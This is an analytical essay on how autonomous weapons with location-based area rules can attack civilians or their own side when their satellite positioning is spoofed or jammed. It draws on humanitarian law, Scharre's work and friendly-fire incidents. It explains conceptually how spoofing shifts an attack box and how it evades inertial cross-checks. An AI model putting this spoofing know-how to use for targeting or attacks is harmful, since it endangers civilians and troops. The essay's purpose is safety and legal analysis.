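# Autonomous weapons that attack indiscriminately when captured or spoofed

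## Autonomous weapons, satellite positioning and the ways control is lost

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. If its instructions depend on location, it needs an accurate estimate of its own position to follow them correctly, and an enemy can falsify that estimate.

Suppose a commander draws a box on a map, two kilometres on each side, around an enemy trench line that civilians left months ago, and sends a drone to attack any person inside the box. On the way, an enemy transmitter feeds the drone's satellite receiver false signals. The drone's computer now places it over the trenches when it is actually over a village or the airfield it took off from. Nothing on board has broken, but the drone attacks because its software confirms that the reported position is inside the box and that the camera shows a person.

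An area rule is an order to attack any target of a broad class inside set coordinates. The offset is the gap between a weapon's reported position and its true position. Under an area rule, the weapon distinguishes soldiers from everyone else only by location, so a large enough offset removes that distinction.

### Who can stop the weapon

The United States Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons whose operator can override them, according to DefenseScoop's report on the department's revised directive, *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted similar wording on 4 September 2026. It covers combinations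 of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and no intervention by the human operator. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari objects that "capable" may include any distant sensor that could feed a target to the weapon.

The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats target selection as the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon, because selection separates these weapons from software that advises a human and from missiles that fly to a target a human has already picked.

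Accounts differ on how widespread autonomous weapons are. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report from September, said countries were already developing and using them. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) said in March that they were not yet in widespread development and that US policy does not prohibit them. No treaty specifically regulates them. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in November the convention's members gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding.

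Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorted human control into three kinds. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine waits for a person to approve each attack. In supervised operation, it carries on unless a person steps in. In fully autonomous operation, nobody can step in while it works. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) compares fully autonomous operation to a household thermostat whose owner is away and finds out how it worked only after coming home.

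A person who must approve each attack may well approve the wrong one if their map shows the wrong position. But the weapon cannot attack again without approval, so the person has a chance to notice the error after the first attack. Supervision is weaker, because the weapon keeps operating while the supervisor works out that something is wrong, decides what to do and gets a command through. Scharre compares this to offering a driver the steering wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, which gives only the illusion of control.

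Supervision also needs a working radio link. If an enemy blocks the link, a supervised weapon becomes fully autonomous without anybody on its own side having decided that it should. The Congressional Research Service gives operation where communications are poor or absent as the expected benefit of these weapons, so a military most wants to use them where it is least able to call them off. The weapon's designers choose what it does when it loses the link, which is called its fallback.

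### How a receiver finds its position, and how an enemy can mislead it

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), of which the American GPS is the best known, work by timing. Each satellite broadcasts a signal carrying the time of transmission and information about the satellite's orbit. The receiver measures how late the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance. Three exact distances would be enough to fix a point near the Earth, but the receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, and an error of a millionth of a second shifts every distance by about 300 metres. So the receiver treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and uses a fourth satellite. Khan et al. (2021), in *On GPS spoofing of aerial platforms*, set out the calculation, which in slightly tidied form is one equation for each satellite *i*:

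Rᵢ = √[(xᵢ − X)² + (yᵢ − Y)² + (zᵢ − Z)²] + c·δ

Here Rᵢ is the measured distance, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) the satellite's position, (X, Y, Z) the receiver's position, c the speed of light and δ the clock error. Solving four equations gives the four unknowns X, Y, Z and δ. The equations contain no term for where a signal came from. If the delays and orbits are false but consistent with one another, the solution is a plausible but wrong position.

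Two features of satellite positioning make false signals feasible. The real signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground. Clements and Clements (2025), in *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference*, compare them to a 50-watt light bulb seen from 2,000 kilometres away. The codes that mark a civilian signal as coming from a particular satellite are also public, as *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing* (2025) explains, so a transmitter on the ground can produce signals with valid codes.

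This openness is deliberate, since it lets anyone build a receiver. GPS also carries an encrypted military signal, which an enemy cannot generate without the key. Europe's Galileo system has added a way to authenticate its civilian navigation messages, although Khan et al. note that this leaves the distance measurements unauthenticated. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) reports that the vast majority of receivers do not yet support authentication at all, and that an adversary can still record genuine signals and replay them. A weapon's exposure to spoofing therefore depends heavily on which receiver its maker fitted. Khan et al. say that pressure to make drones smaller, lighter and cheaper has often led vendors to neglect security.

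Jamming drowns out a signal so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a jammed receiver cannot compute a position, while a spoofed one computes a false position, velocity or time. This difference matters greatly for a weapon. If its signal is jammed, the navigation system can detect the loss and switch to another method, such as inertial or terrain navigation, as *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) describes. Successful spoofing gives the software no reason to switch, so even an excellent fallback for lost navigation never starts.

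Inertial navigation is the usual second source of position. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure how the vehicle speeds up and turns, and a computer adds these movements to a known starting point. The calculation uses no outside signal, so nobody can jam or spoof it by radio. However, its errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, the position error grows with the square of the elapsed time, reaching 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. Better instruments drift more slowly, but they cost more and may weigh more.

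A sudden jump of several kilometres in the satellite position should reveal spoofing if the inertial unit measures no matching acceleration. This check is independent only if the inertial unit does not rely on satellite data. Many systems use the satellite position to correct inertial drift, so their two sources are not fully independent. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* reports that some published spoofing research concentrates on false positions that change slowly enough to pass such a comparison.

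### Indiscriminate attacks and accurate mistakes

"Indiscriminate" has a legal meaning, which Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions supplies. ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the definition in three parts. An attack is indiscriminate if:

- the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective;
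- the attacker uses a method or means of combat that nobody can direct at a specific military objective; or
- the attacker uses a method or means whose effects nobody can limit as humanitarian law requires.

In each case, the attack must also, as a result, be of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. Biological weapons illustrate the third part, because an attacker can aim them at a barracks but cannot control where the infection spreads. The ICRC regards the whole definition as customary law, which also binds states that are not party to the Protocol.

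An accurate attack on the wrong target differs from an indiscriminate attack. If an operator mistakes a school for a headquarters and hits it with a missile, the operator still aimed at a particular object. The legal argument will mostly be about how carefully the operator checked what it was.

The spoofed drone falls between the two. Its commander aimed at a trench line, a legitimate objective, so to the commander the strike on the village looks like an accurate attack that hit the wrong place by mistake. But the drone could tell a trench from a village only by the coordinates, and once those were false it struck whoever was below. A commander who knew that spoofing was common in the area and sent the drone anyway has arguably chosen a means that nobody could direct at a specific objective there, which meets the second part of the definition. That argument seems strong to the extent that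 the deception was foreseeable and fairly weak otherwise.

The area rule has a legal difficulty even with perfect navigation. Article 51, as reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, also protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A test for "any person" does not check whether someone is taking part in hostilities, so the order is defensible only if the box really holds no civilians. Friendly fire, an attack that hits one's own or allied forces, mostly falls outside the article, which exists to protect civilians. The Pentagon uses the term "unintended engagement" for both civilian harm and friendly fire. The definition Scharre quotes covers any damage to people or objects that the operators did not mean to target, as well as unacceptable collateral damage.

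### How much harm before someone intervenes

Scharre measures the stakes by damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. This depends on the inherent hazard of the task (a weapon that hunts people endangers civilians more than one that hunts tanks), how long it takes before someone can intervene, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how wide an area it can reach.

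He compares weapons that could all use the same seeker to find enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that crashes into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the seeker mistakes a friendly radar for a hostile one, each weapon can destroy only one wrong target, but the Harpy has far more time and space in which to find it. A hypothetical reusable drone that carried several missiles and stayed airborne for 8 to 24 hours could repeat the error until it ran out of missiles.

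Scharre gives no formula, but a simple one captures most of this. Let *r* be the number of attacks per minute, *T* the minutes until someone stops the weapon, *M* the ammunition, *N* the number of wrong targets within reach and *h* the people harmed per attack. Then the damage potential is roughly

D = h × (the smallest of r·T, M and N).

In an invented example, a drone carries eight munitions, attacks every two minutes and harms two people each time, with plenty of people in range. If a supervisor stops it after six minutes, it has made three attacks and harmed six people. If nobody can reach it to stop it, it makes all eight attacks within sixteen minutes and harms sixteen people. If a person had to approve each attack, it might make only one attack.

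Suppose a hundred such drones, with the same software and the same flaw, all fail at once. With no intervention they make 800 attacks and harm 1,600 people. A single command that halts the whole fleet after six minutes cuts this to 300 attacks. A supervisor who has to stop the drones individually may do tolerably well with one but is almost useless with a hundred. If the supervisor stops the first after six minutes and one more each minute after that, only 30 of the 800 attacks are prevented, because by the sixteenth minute every drone still flying has used up its ammunition.

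Scharre puts great weight on this total across all weapons that share a flaw. People make mistakes too, but thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment. The arithmetic supports him, although a shared flaw does not raise the average number of wrong attacks. If each drone has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a mission, the fleet averages eight wrong attacks per mission, whether the drones fail independently or all together. If they fail independently, about one drone goes wrong on a typical mission, whereas a shared flaw produces, on average, no wrong attacks on 99 missions out of 100 and 800 on the other. A test programme could easily include only missions on which the flaw does not appear, and an enemy who finds it can choose when to trigger it.

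Spoofing only partly fits this worst case, because a false signal reaches only the receivers within range of the transmitter. Drones spread along a whole front may share the weakness without all receiving the signal, but a hundred drones sent together into one box could all receive it.

### Routes to loss of control

A weapon can malfunction without any enemy action. Eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the International Date Line, an interaction that testing had missed. False data, such as a spoofed position, gives the software wrong inputs without altering it. Capture means that an enemy gains control of the weapon by seizing it, taking over its link or altering its software. An enemy who has learned how a weapon reacts can also stage the situation that triggers the reaction, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. The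 reactions an enemy can learn include the weapon's fallback.

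## What a weapon does when it is unsure: hold fire or attack

Designers can broadly choose between a harmless and a lethal fallback for when an input or link that a weapon normally relies on is lost or can no longer be trusted. In a harmless fallback, the weapon holds fire, disarms, lands or destroys itself. In a lethal fallback, it keeps attacking with fewer checks than before. A lethal fallback need not be indiscriminate, since the remaining checks may work tolerably well. The danger is greatest when the missing check was the one that kept civilians and friendly troops from becoming targets.

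### Failing by default to indiscriminate killing

A weapon fails by default to indiscriminate killing when all of the following are true:

- it has lost a check, meaning that the check's result no longer depends on the fact it was supposed to test;
- it stays armed and able to attack;
- what remains of its rule no longer separates lawful targets from everyone else.

"By default" means that the attacks follow from instructions already on board. Nobody has to give a new order or want the outcome.

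This definition of a lost check covers spoofing as well as jamming, because a spoofed position reading depends on the enemy's transmitter, not on the weapon's actual location. A spoofed weapon keeps following its ordinary rule instead of a fallback, but the people below are in the same danger as when a weapon is jammed.

How well a rule separates people is a matter of degree. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the people within reach are lawful targets. Suppose also that the remaining rule leads the weapon to attack a lawful target with probability *a* and anyone else with probability *b*. Then the fraction of its attacks that fall on lawful targets is

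s = p·a / [p·a + (1 − p)·b].

If *a* equals *b*, as it does under a rule to attack "any person", then *s* equals *p*, and the weapon does no better than picking at random from the people in the area. In a village of 200 people, four of them fighters, an average of 98 attacks out of 100 would hit people who are not fighters. Even a rule that was 50 times as likely to pick out a fighter would be wrong about half the time, because the other villagers outnumber the fighters 49 to 1.

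A weapon that merely continues an approved mission does not fail in this sense. If a cruise missile loses its data link halfway to a bunker and flies on, it is armed and cannot be recalled, but a person chose the bunker before launch and the missile did not need the link to tell the bunker from other buildings. Approval can become outdated, however. A truck that carried ammunition when the operator approved the attack may be carrying refugees three hours later. If the operator would have seen this and called off the attack, losing the link removed a safeguard. The claim that a weapon is only finishing an approved mission therefore gets weaker the longer it flies and the more its target can move.

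Deliberate "fail-deadly" systems are a different case. Nuclear strategists use the term for arrangements that keep retaliation possible, or start it, when an enemy destroys the leadership. By most published accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system, once switched on in a crisis, checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a broken link to the General Staff. If it found both, it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker. British prime ministers write sealed letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, with instructions in case a strike destroys the government. Both arrangements were designed for a loss of contact, and retaliation may be the intended response. It could kill far more civilians than any drone, but it would not be a malfunction. Fail-deadly systems deter only if the enemy knows or suspects they exist, whereas even the commander who launches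 a drone may not know it has a lethal fallback.

A military could try to deter jamming by announcing that its drones become less selective about targets when jammed. This seems a poor threat because it deters only an enemy who cares about the casualties, while any other enemy would learn how to cause a massacre and blame the drone's owner.

False alarms are the constant danger of fail-deadly systems. In the best-known one, which Scharre recounts, a Soviet warning system reported on 26 September 1983 that five American missiles were on their way. Soviet doctrine required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack to his superiors. Petrov checked the warning against his own idea of how a nuclear war would start, a check that was not in the system. He thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had picked up sunlight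 reflecting off clouds.

### A landmine, a loitering munition, a sentry gun and a rifle

An ordinary anti-personnel mine explodes under whoever treads on it, so it is indiscriminate even when it works perfectly. It never had a check to lose, so by the definition above it does not fail by default. Whatever separation there is between intended targets and everyone else comes from outside the mine, through fences, warning signs, maps and soldiers who remember where they dug. The minefield as a whole can fail by default, because the mines stay armed when the front moves, the fence falls down or somebody loses the map. Some mines have fuses that need a battery, and these fall back to a harmless state without anyone's help when the battery runs out.

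Scharre also links autonomous weapons to mines, an idea he credits to John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. A weapon that no longer responds to commands causes trouble even if it never attacks anyone, because people have to keep out of its way. The result could be "accidental mining" over a much wider area than a minefield covers.

An anti-radar loitering munition such as the Harpy flies around looking for radar signals and dives into the source. If a radar's crew switches it off after the munition has found it, what happens next depends largely on how the munition was designed. If it goes back to searching for the same type of radar, it has lost one target but still follows its original targeting rule, so nothing has failed. If it dives at the radar's last known position, it will probably hit a fixed site, but a radar mounted on a truck may have driven away, and somebody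 else may be on that stretch of road. If it widens its search to any strong transmitter, it could find an airport's radar or a merchant ship's. This lethal fallback comes close to the definition of failure, although most transmitters in a war zone may still be military. An observer watching the munition in normal flight could not tell which of these responses to expect.

Sentry guns watch a border or the edge of a base. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a record of an expert meeting, describes one called Sentry Tech, an automated gun on a pillbox that can carry light weapons or anti-tank weapons. A gun of this general kind might require an operator to look at the camera picture and approve each shot. If someone cut the cable and the gun then fired at any person in its field of view, it would fully meet the definition, because it would still be armed but would have lost the operator's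 judgement, and its sensors could not distinguish a raider from a farmer.

The obvious alternative is to lock the gun, but then a raider can get past it with only a pair of wire cutters, and the soldiers asleep behind it may die. This is a real argument for a lethal fallback, and probably why the question persists. A third design locks the gun, sounds an alarm and sends guards to look. It uses some of the manpower that the gun was supposed to save, but neither the farmer nor the sleeping soldiers bear the whole risk.

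A captured rifle passes the test easily because it had no check to lose and its new holder still chooses every target, however badly. An owner-recognition lock would raise the same question on a smaller scale, because its designer has to decide whether a flat battery leaves the rifle locked or unlocked. A police force would probably want it unlocked, while a parent would want it locked. A captured autonomous weapon resembles the ordinary rifle if the enemy gives it new targets, and an abandoned minefield if it keeps applying its old rule in a place the rule wasn't written for.

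### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air-defence crews have lived with this choice for decades, because many of the objects on their radar are ones they cannot identify. American and NATO forces use three standing orders:

- Under *weapons hold*, crews fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- Under *weapons tight*, crews fire only at objects that they have positively identified as hostile.
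- Under *weapons free*, crews fire at any object that they have not positively identified as friendly.

Weapons tight forbids attacking an unidentified aircraft until somebody shows that it is an enemy, whereas weapons free allows the attack unless somebody shows that it is a friend. An area rule resembles weapons free applied to a piece of ground, but a bare instruction to attack any person inside a box makes no exception, even for identified friends.

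Each order trades one error against another. The crew can shoot at a friend or a civilian, or they can let an enemy through. As long as the evidence is imperfect, a commander who wants fewer errors of one kind has to accept more of the other. Let *q* be the probability that an unidentified object is hostile, *W* the harm done by shooting at it if it is not, and *L* the harm done by letting it through if it is. Firing causes less expected harm than holding when

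q > W / (W + L).

In an invented example, an object is either a friendly jet with two people aboard or a missile that will kill twenty. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire if the probability that the object is a missile is above 2/22, or about 9 per cent. A crew who think the object is probably friendly may therefore still be right to fire on this measure, so weapons free is less reckless than it first sounds. If the possible friendly jet is replaced by an airliner with 200 people aboard, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent.

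The argument applies poorly to a drone that hunts people. For a crew under missile attack, *L* is their own lives. If a drone lets an enemy soldier go, its owner usually loses only an opportunity that may come again. Scharre mentions that militaries might want a drone to defend itself when an enemy jams its communications, but nobody is on board, so the direct loss is a machine and perhaps its mission. The argument applies better to a sentry gun or a drone guarding a convoy, because these protect people.

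A commander can also change *q*. If friendly aircraft stay out of a zone, an unknown object inside it is much more likely to be an enemy. A speaker at the ICRC's meeting said that the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM), which shoots down incoming shells over military bases, does something similar. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of airliners and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out the zones in which it may fire. The speaker knew of no reported harm to civilians in eleven years. The approach works only if the flight data are complete and current. Another speaker said that Iron Dome, a comparable Israeli system, had stopped almost 90 per cent of its targets but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats.

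### What a missing reply means

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station or aircraft sends a coded signal, and equipment on the other aircraft automatically replies with the right code. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the inquiry into one of the shootings described below, lists five modes, which can work together or alone. Mode 1 uses an unencrypted code, and all coalition aircraft used it in Iraq. Mode 4 is encrypted, so an enemy without the key cannot easily produce a valid reply.

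Identification friend or foe (IFF) can identify only friends. A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one doesn't show that it is an enemy. An enemy missile doesn't send a correct reply, and neither does a friendly jet with a broken transmitter or yesterday's codes, or an airliner that carries no military codes. A fault in the interrogator, which sends the IFF challenge, makes every aircraft appear not to reply.

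The likelihood that an object is hostile when it does not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query depends on how many friends are in the sky and how often their equipment fails. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the American Patriot missile system after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, which the Board described as a ratio of about 4,000 friends to each enemy. If IFF had failed on one sortie in a hundred, a rate chosen for illustration, there would have been 410 silent friends and nine silent missiles, so about 2 per cent of silent objects would have been hostile. With one failure in a thousand, the share rises to 18 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent only if IFF fails no more than about once in 4,500 sorties.

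With the invented threshold of 9 per cent, a crew relying on silence alone should hold fire in the first case and shoot in the second. The sensible default therefore depends on a maintenance statistic that the crew are unlikely to know. In practice, they can also use an object's speed, height and course to distinguish a ballistic missile from a jet quite well. That evidence needs to be good, because the Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many earlier training exercises.

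### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The job of Patriot crews in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, they had no general air-defence role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars like the Patriot's.

Late on 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, two British Tornado jets were returning to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. (Scharre gives the date as 24 March.) The ground crew had checked the second jet's IFF before it started its engines, and its navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. According to the Ministry of Defence's reconstruction, as the jet began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's screen showed such a missile coming straight at the crew. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about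 a minute to decide. Following their rules of engagement, they fired, and their missile killed both men on board the jet.

The RAF's board of inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know about the fault and had no reason to use the procedure for flying home without IFF. The board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any query during the mission. Nobody had loaded the Patriot's Mode 1 codes, which might have offered a second way to identify the jet. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had no wide picture of the surrounding air traffic.

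The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have used the much narrower threat from Iraq. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But waiting would have looked dangerous. FlightGlobal reported that the same battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, and that its newly trained crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

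The British findings suggest that the computer's identification, the IFF and the human operator were not independent, although Scharre describes the shooting as the failure of "three separate, independent systems". The computer used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile, and the board concluded that a single Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The operators, who had been trained to trust the system, then relied on the classification. One failed power supply could therefore disable the IFF, make the computer more likely to misidentify the aircraft, and mislead the crew. A check that did not rely on the transmitter, such as a flight plan or a voice link to someone who knew that Tornados were coming home, would have been independent.

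Even weapons hold, the strictest of the three standing orders, would not have saved the Tornado, because it allows self-defence and the crew believed they were defending themselves.

Afterwards, according to Scharre, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. This default was harmless, but it lasted only until the next alarm. On 2 April, a battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile. The track was false, probably because of electromagnetic interference, possibly from other radars nearby. The operator brought the system to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in automatic-fire mode, so "ready" allowed it to shoot, and the operator either did not know this or had forgotten it. The Patriot fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre thinks it possible that the missile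 was chasing a nonexistent target and its seeker found the Hornet nearby.

The official finding differs somewhat from Scharre's account. A military investigation concluded that two Patriot batteries had misidentified the Hornet itself as an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary did not explain the misidentification. The report took more than 20 months to appear, according to a Washington Post story reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The Defense Science Board also described aircraft that Patriot had classified as missiles, which fits the official version better than Scharre's, but it conceded that there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

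If Scharre is right about the last step, a weapon that holds fire by default can still attack by mistake when the procedure for leaving that default is poorly designed. On that battery, the same action readied the weapon and allowed it to fire. A separate command to fire would have given the operator another chance to notice that no missile was coming.

Scharre counts the two shootings among 11 Patriot engagements during the invasion, or 18 per cent, which Army investigators called unacceptable. He sets this against 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition sorties, which works out at one aircraft lost for every 20,500 sorties. Both figures are correct. The first is the one to use when asking how far to trust a Patriot that is about to fire, and it is alarming. The second describes the risk to a pilot on a typical flight, and it is small. With so many batteries watching so many flights, the Board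 estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to show up. (The errors ran in the other direction too: an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy one.)

The Tornado case meets only part of the definition of failing by default. The battery stayed armed after losing a check, but the rest of its rule still distinguished almost all aircraft from missiles. Whether the system's complexity caused these failures is a separate dispute.

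Twenty-one years later, on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking the ship's group that night. Both airmen ejected safely. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another Hornet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship's own IFF had been failing intermittently and the sailors on watch did not know it was out of action. They therefore took the lack of IFF replies as evidence about the jets rather than a fault on their ship. The Navy later found the same IFF problem across its surface fleet. Investigators still judged that the captain was wrong to fire, given the information he had, and noted that some calls to cease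 fire went unheard or ignored.

### Tower 22 and the cost of a miss

On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The next day, Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, quoted unnamed officials who said that its defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning at the same time, and so made no effort to shoot it down. On that account, the defenders made the opposite mistake from the one in the Tornado case, because they gave an unknown object the benefit of the doubt.

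Later evidence does not support this. An early assessment, reported in a Washington Post story that The Spokesman-Review carried, was that the drone had flown too low for the base to detect, so nobody could have mistaken it for anything. The Washington Post (2025) later obtained part of the Army's investigation report. The Army withheld more than half of the 4,500-plus pages and redacted much of the rest, but the findings that the newspaper could report also contradicted the early assessment. The radar had shown an unknown object approaching from the south at about 5:31 a.m. The watch team and their main camera were following the friendly drone as it landed. Nobody assessed the new object, and about four minutes later it exploded in the living quarters. Members of the team told investigators that they had seen no drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought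 too distant to matter.

The friendly drone appears to have been a distraction, and the attackers may have timed their strike for its landing. Investigators also blamed exhaustion, poor training and a night crew who "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".

Tower 22 is weak evidence for shooting at unidentified objects because the base could not shoot down drones. It had only electronic systems meant to disable them or throw them off course, and four months before the attack the Army's regional command had turned down its request for a weapon that could bring them down. The crew could, however, have ordered everyone to take cover. A false alarm would make 350 people lose some sleep, so the threshold for raising the alarm should be extremely low, far below the threshold for firing a missile. A system that is unsure can often do something useful that kills nobody, so holding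 fire and attacking are not its only options.

Both errors occurred in Kuwait in the opening days of the war with Iran in 2026. An Iranian drone evaded the defences there and killed six American soldiers, according to an Army inquiry covered in ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). On 2 March, Kuwaiti air defences apparently shot down three American F-15E fighters, and all six crew members survived (Abraham, *Iran war*, 2026). On 4 December, an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to a preliminary military finding reported in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The finding described the incident as "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's new term for friendly fire.

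## How a false position can turn an area attack on a friendly base

A weapon with an area rule can attack its own side because it is in the wrong place, even if it misidentifies nothing. The crews who shot down friendly aircraft, by contrast, had misidentified something on a screen.

### The area rule in symbols

Let *A* be the ground inside the box and *T* the target class. The weapon reports its position as *r* and, to keep things simple, attacks only what lies directly beneath it. The area rule is then:

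attack *x* if *r* is in *A* and *x* belongs to *T*.

If the weapon's true position is *p* and the offset is *d*, then

r = p + d.

The weapon passes the location test when its reported position, p + d, is in A. This happens when its true position, p, is in A − d, which is the box shifted by −d. So the weapon attacks an area of the same shape and size as the one the commander chose, but in a different place. If false signals push the reported position east, the attack moves west by the same distance.

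Testing the target's position instead of the weapon's own makes no difference if the weapon calculates the target's position from its own. A designer might prefer this test because most weapons can see some way ahead. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish AI company Scaleout, describes such a calculation in a drone the company tested. The software estimates an object's distance from its apparent size, then combines this with the drone's own position and orientation to get the object's coordinates. If the object is at *t*, a drone with offset *d* places it at *t* + *d*, and the ground under attack is again *A* − *d*.

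The navigation software also steers by *r*. To reach the centre of the box, *c*, it flies the weapon until r = c, when the true position is c − d, the centre of the shifted box. The weapon therefore goes to the wrong place and is authorised to attack there, because steering and authorisation both use the same false position. If authorisation used a separate, accurate position, the weapon would still arrive in the wrong place but would not attack.

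### A base and a trench

For example, a friendly base might be at kilometre 0 on a line running towards the enemy, with an attack box from kilometre 10 to kilometre 12. If the weapon's measured position is 11 km too far towards the enemy, the attack shifts to between kilometre −1 and kilometre +1, with the base in the middle.

The drone's route depends on when the offset begins. If it begins before take-off, the drone reports kilometre 11 while it is still on the runway and could attack as soon as it is armed. If the false signals start when the drone is at kilometre 5, the reported position jumps to kilometre 16, which is beyond the box, so the navigation software turns the drone round. When the drone has flown back to kilometre 1, it reports kilometre 12 and starts to attack, although the autopilot has worked correctly throughout. It has flown nine kilometres in all, less than the ten it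 needed to reach the real box, so it has enough fuel.

At the front the distances are much shorter. Suppose a friendly trench is at 0 and the attack box runs from 300 to 1,300 metres in front of it. An offset of +200 metres moves the box to between 100 and 1,100 metres, which misses the trench but covers a patrol 150 metres in front of it. An offset of +500 metres moves the box to between −200 and 800 metres, which covers the trench as well.

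| Box as drawn | Offset | Ground attacked | Friendly position at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 km | +4 km | 6 to 8 km | Outside |
| 10 to 12 km | +11 km | −1 to +1 km | Inside |
| 300 to 1,300 m | +200 m | 100 to 1,100 m | Outside |
| 300 to 1,300 m | +500 m | −200 to 800 m | Inside |

A friendly position at 0 comes under attack whenever *d* is in *A*. The dangerous offsets therefore run from +10 to +12 km for the base and from +300 to +1,300 metres for the trench. The smallest dangerous offset equals the distance from the friendly position to the near edge of the box, and a wider box gives the enemy more room for error. A commander can reduce the danger by moving the near edge further out, but this leaves out the enemy soldiers closest to the trench, who are probably the ones the commander most wants to stop.

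The +4 km row matters because the enemy may only want to move the attack off its own troops, which any offset above +2 km does. At +4 km, the drone attacks any village between kilometre 6 and kilometre 8, although neither side chose it as a target.

On a real map, the offset has a direction as well as a length. If an error of 11 km points in a random direction and the box is two kilometres square, the attack covers the centre of the base for only about 10 degrees out of 360, or 3 per cent of directions. The trench is at much greater risk. If the trench and the box both stretch a long way along the front, an error of 500 metres puts the trench under attack whenever it shifts the box at least 300 metres towards the trench, which happens for about 30 per cent of directions. An accidental error is therefore unlikely to send a drone to a distant base, and an attack there would suggest that somebody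 had chosen the offset.

### No-attack zones and target classes

The obvious remedy is to draw a second shape on the map, a no-attack zone around the base, and forbid the weapon to fire inside it. Call the zone *N*. The rule becomes:

attack *x* if *r* is in *A*, *r* is not in *N*, and *x* belongs to *T*.

Suppose the zone runs from kilometre −3 to kilometre +3. With an offset of +11 km, a drone directly over the base reports its position as kilometre 11, which is inside the box but outside the zone, so it attacks. The offset shifts the zone along with the box, so the zone now protects the ground from kilometre −14 to kilometre −8, well behind the base.

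This zone gives no protection against a false position, whatever the offset. The box and the zone don't overlap on the map, so any reported position inside the box is outside the zone, and the zone never stops an attack that the box allows. The zone can still catch a different mistake, such as an officer drawing the box too close to the base, and it would restrain a weapon whose lethal fallback ignores the box.

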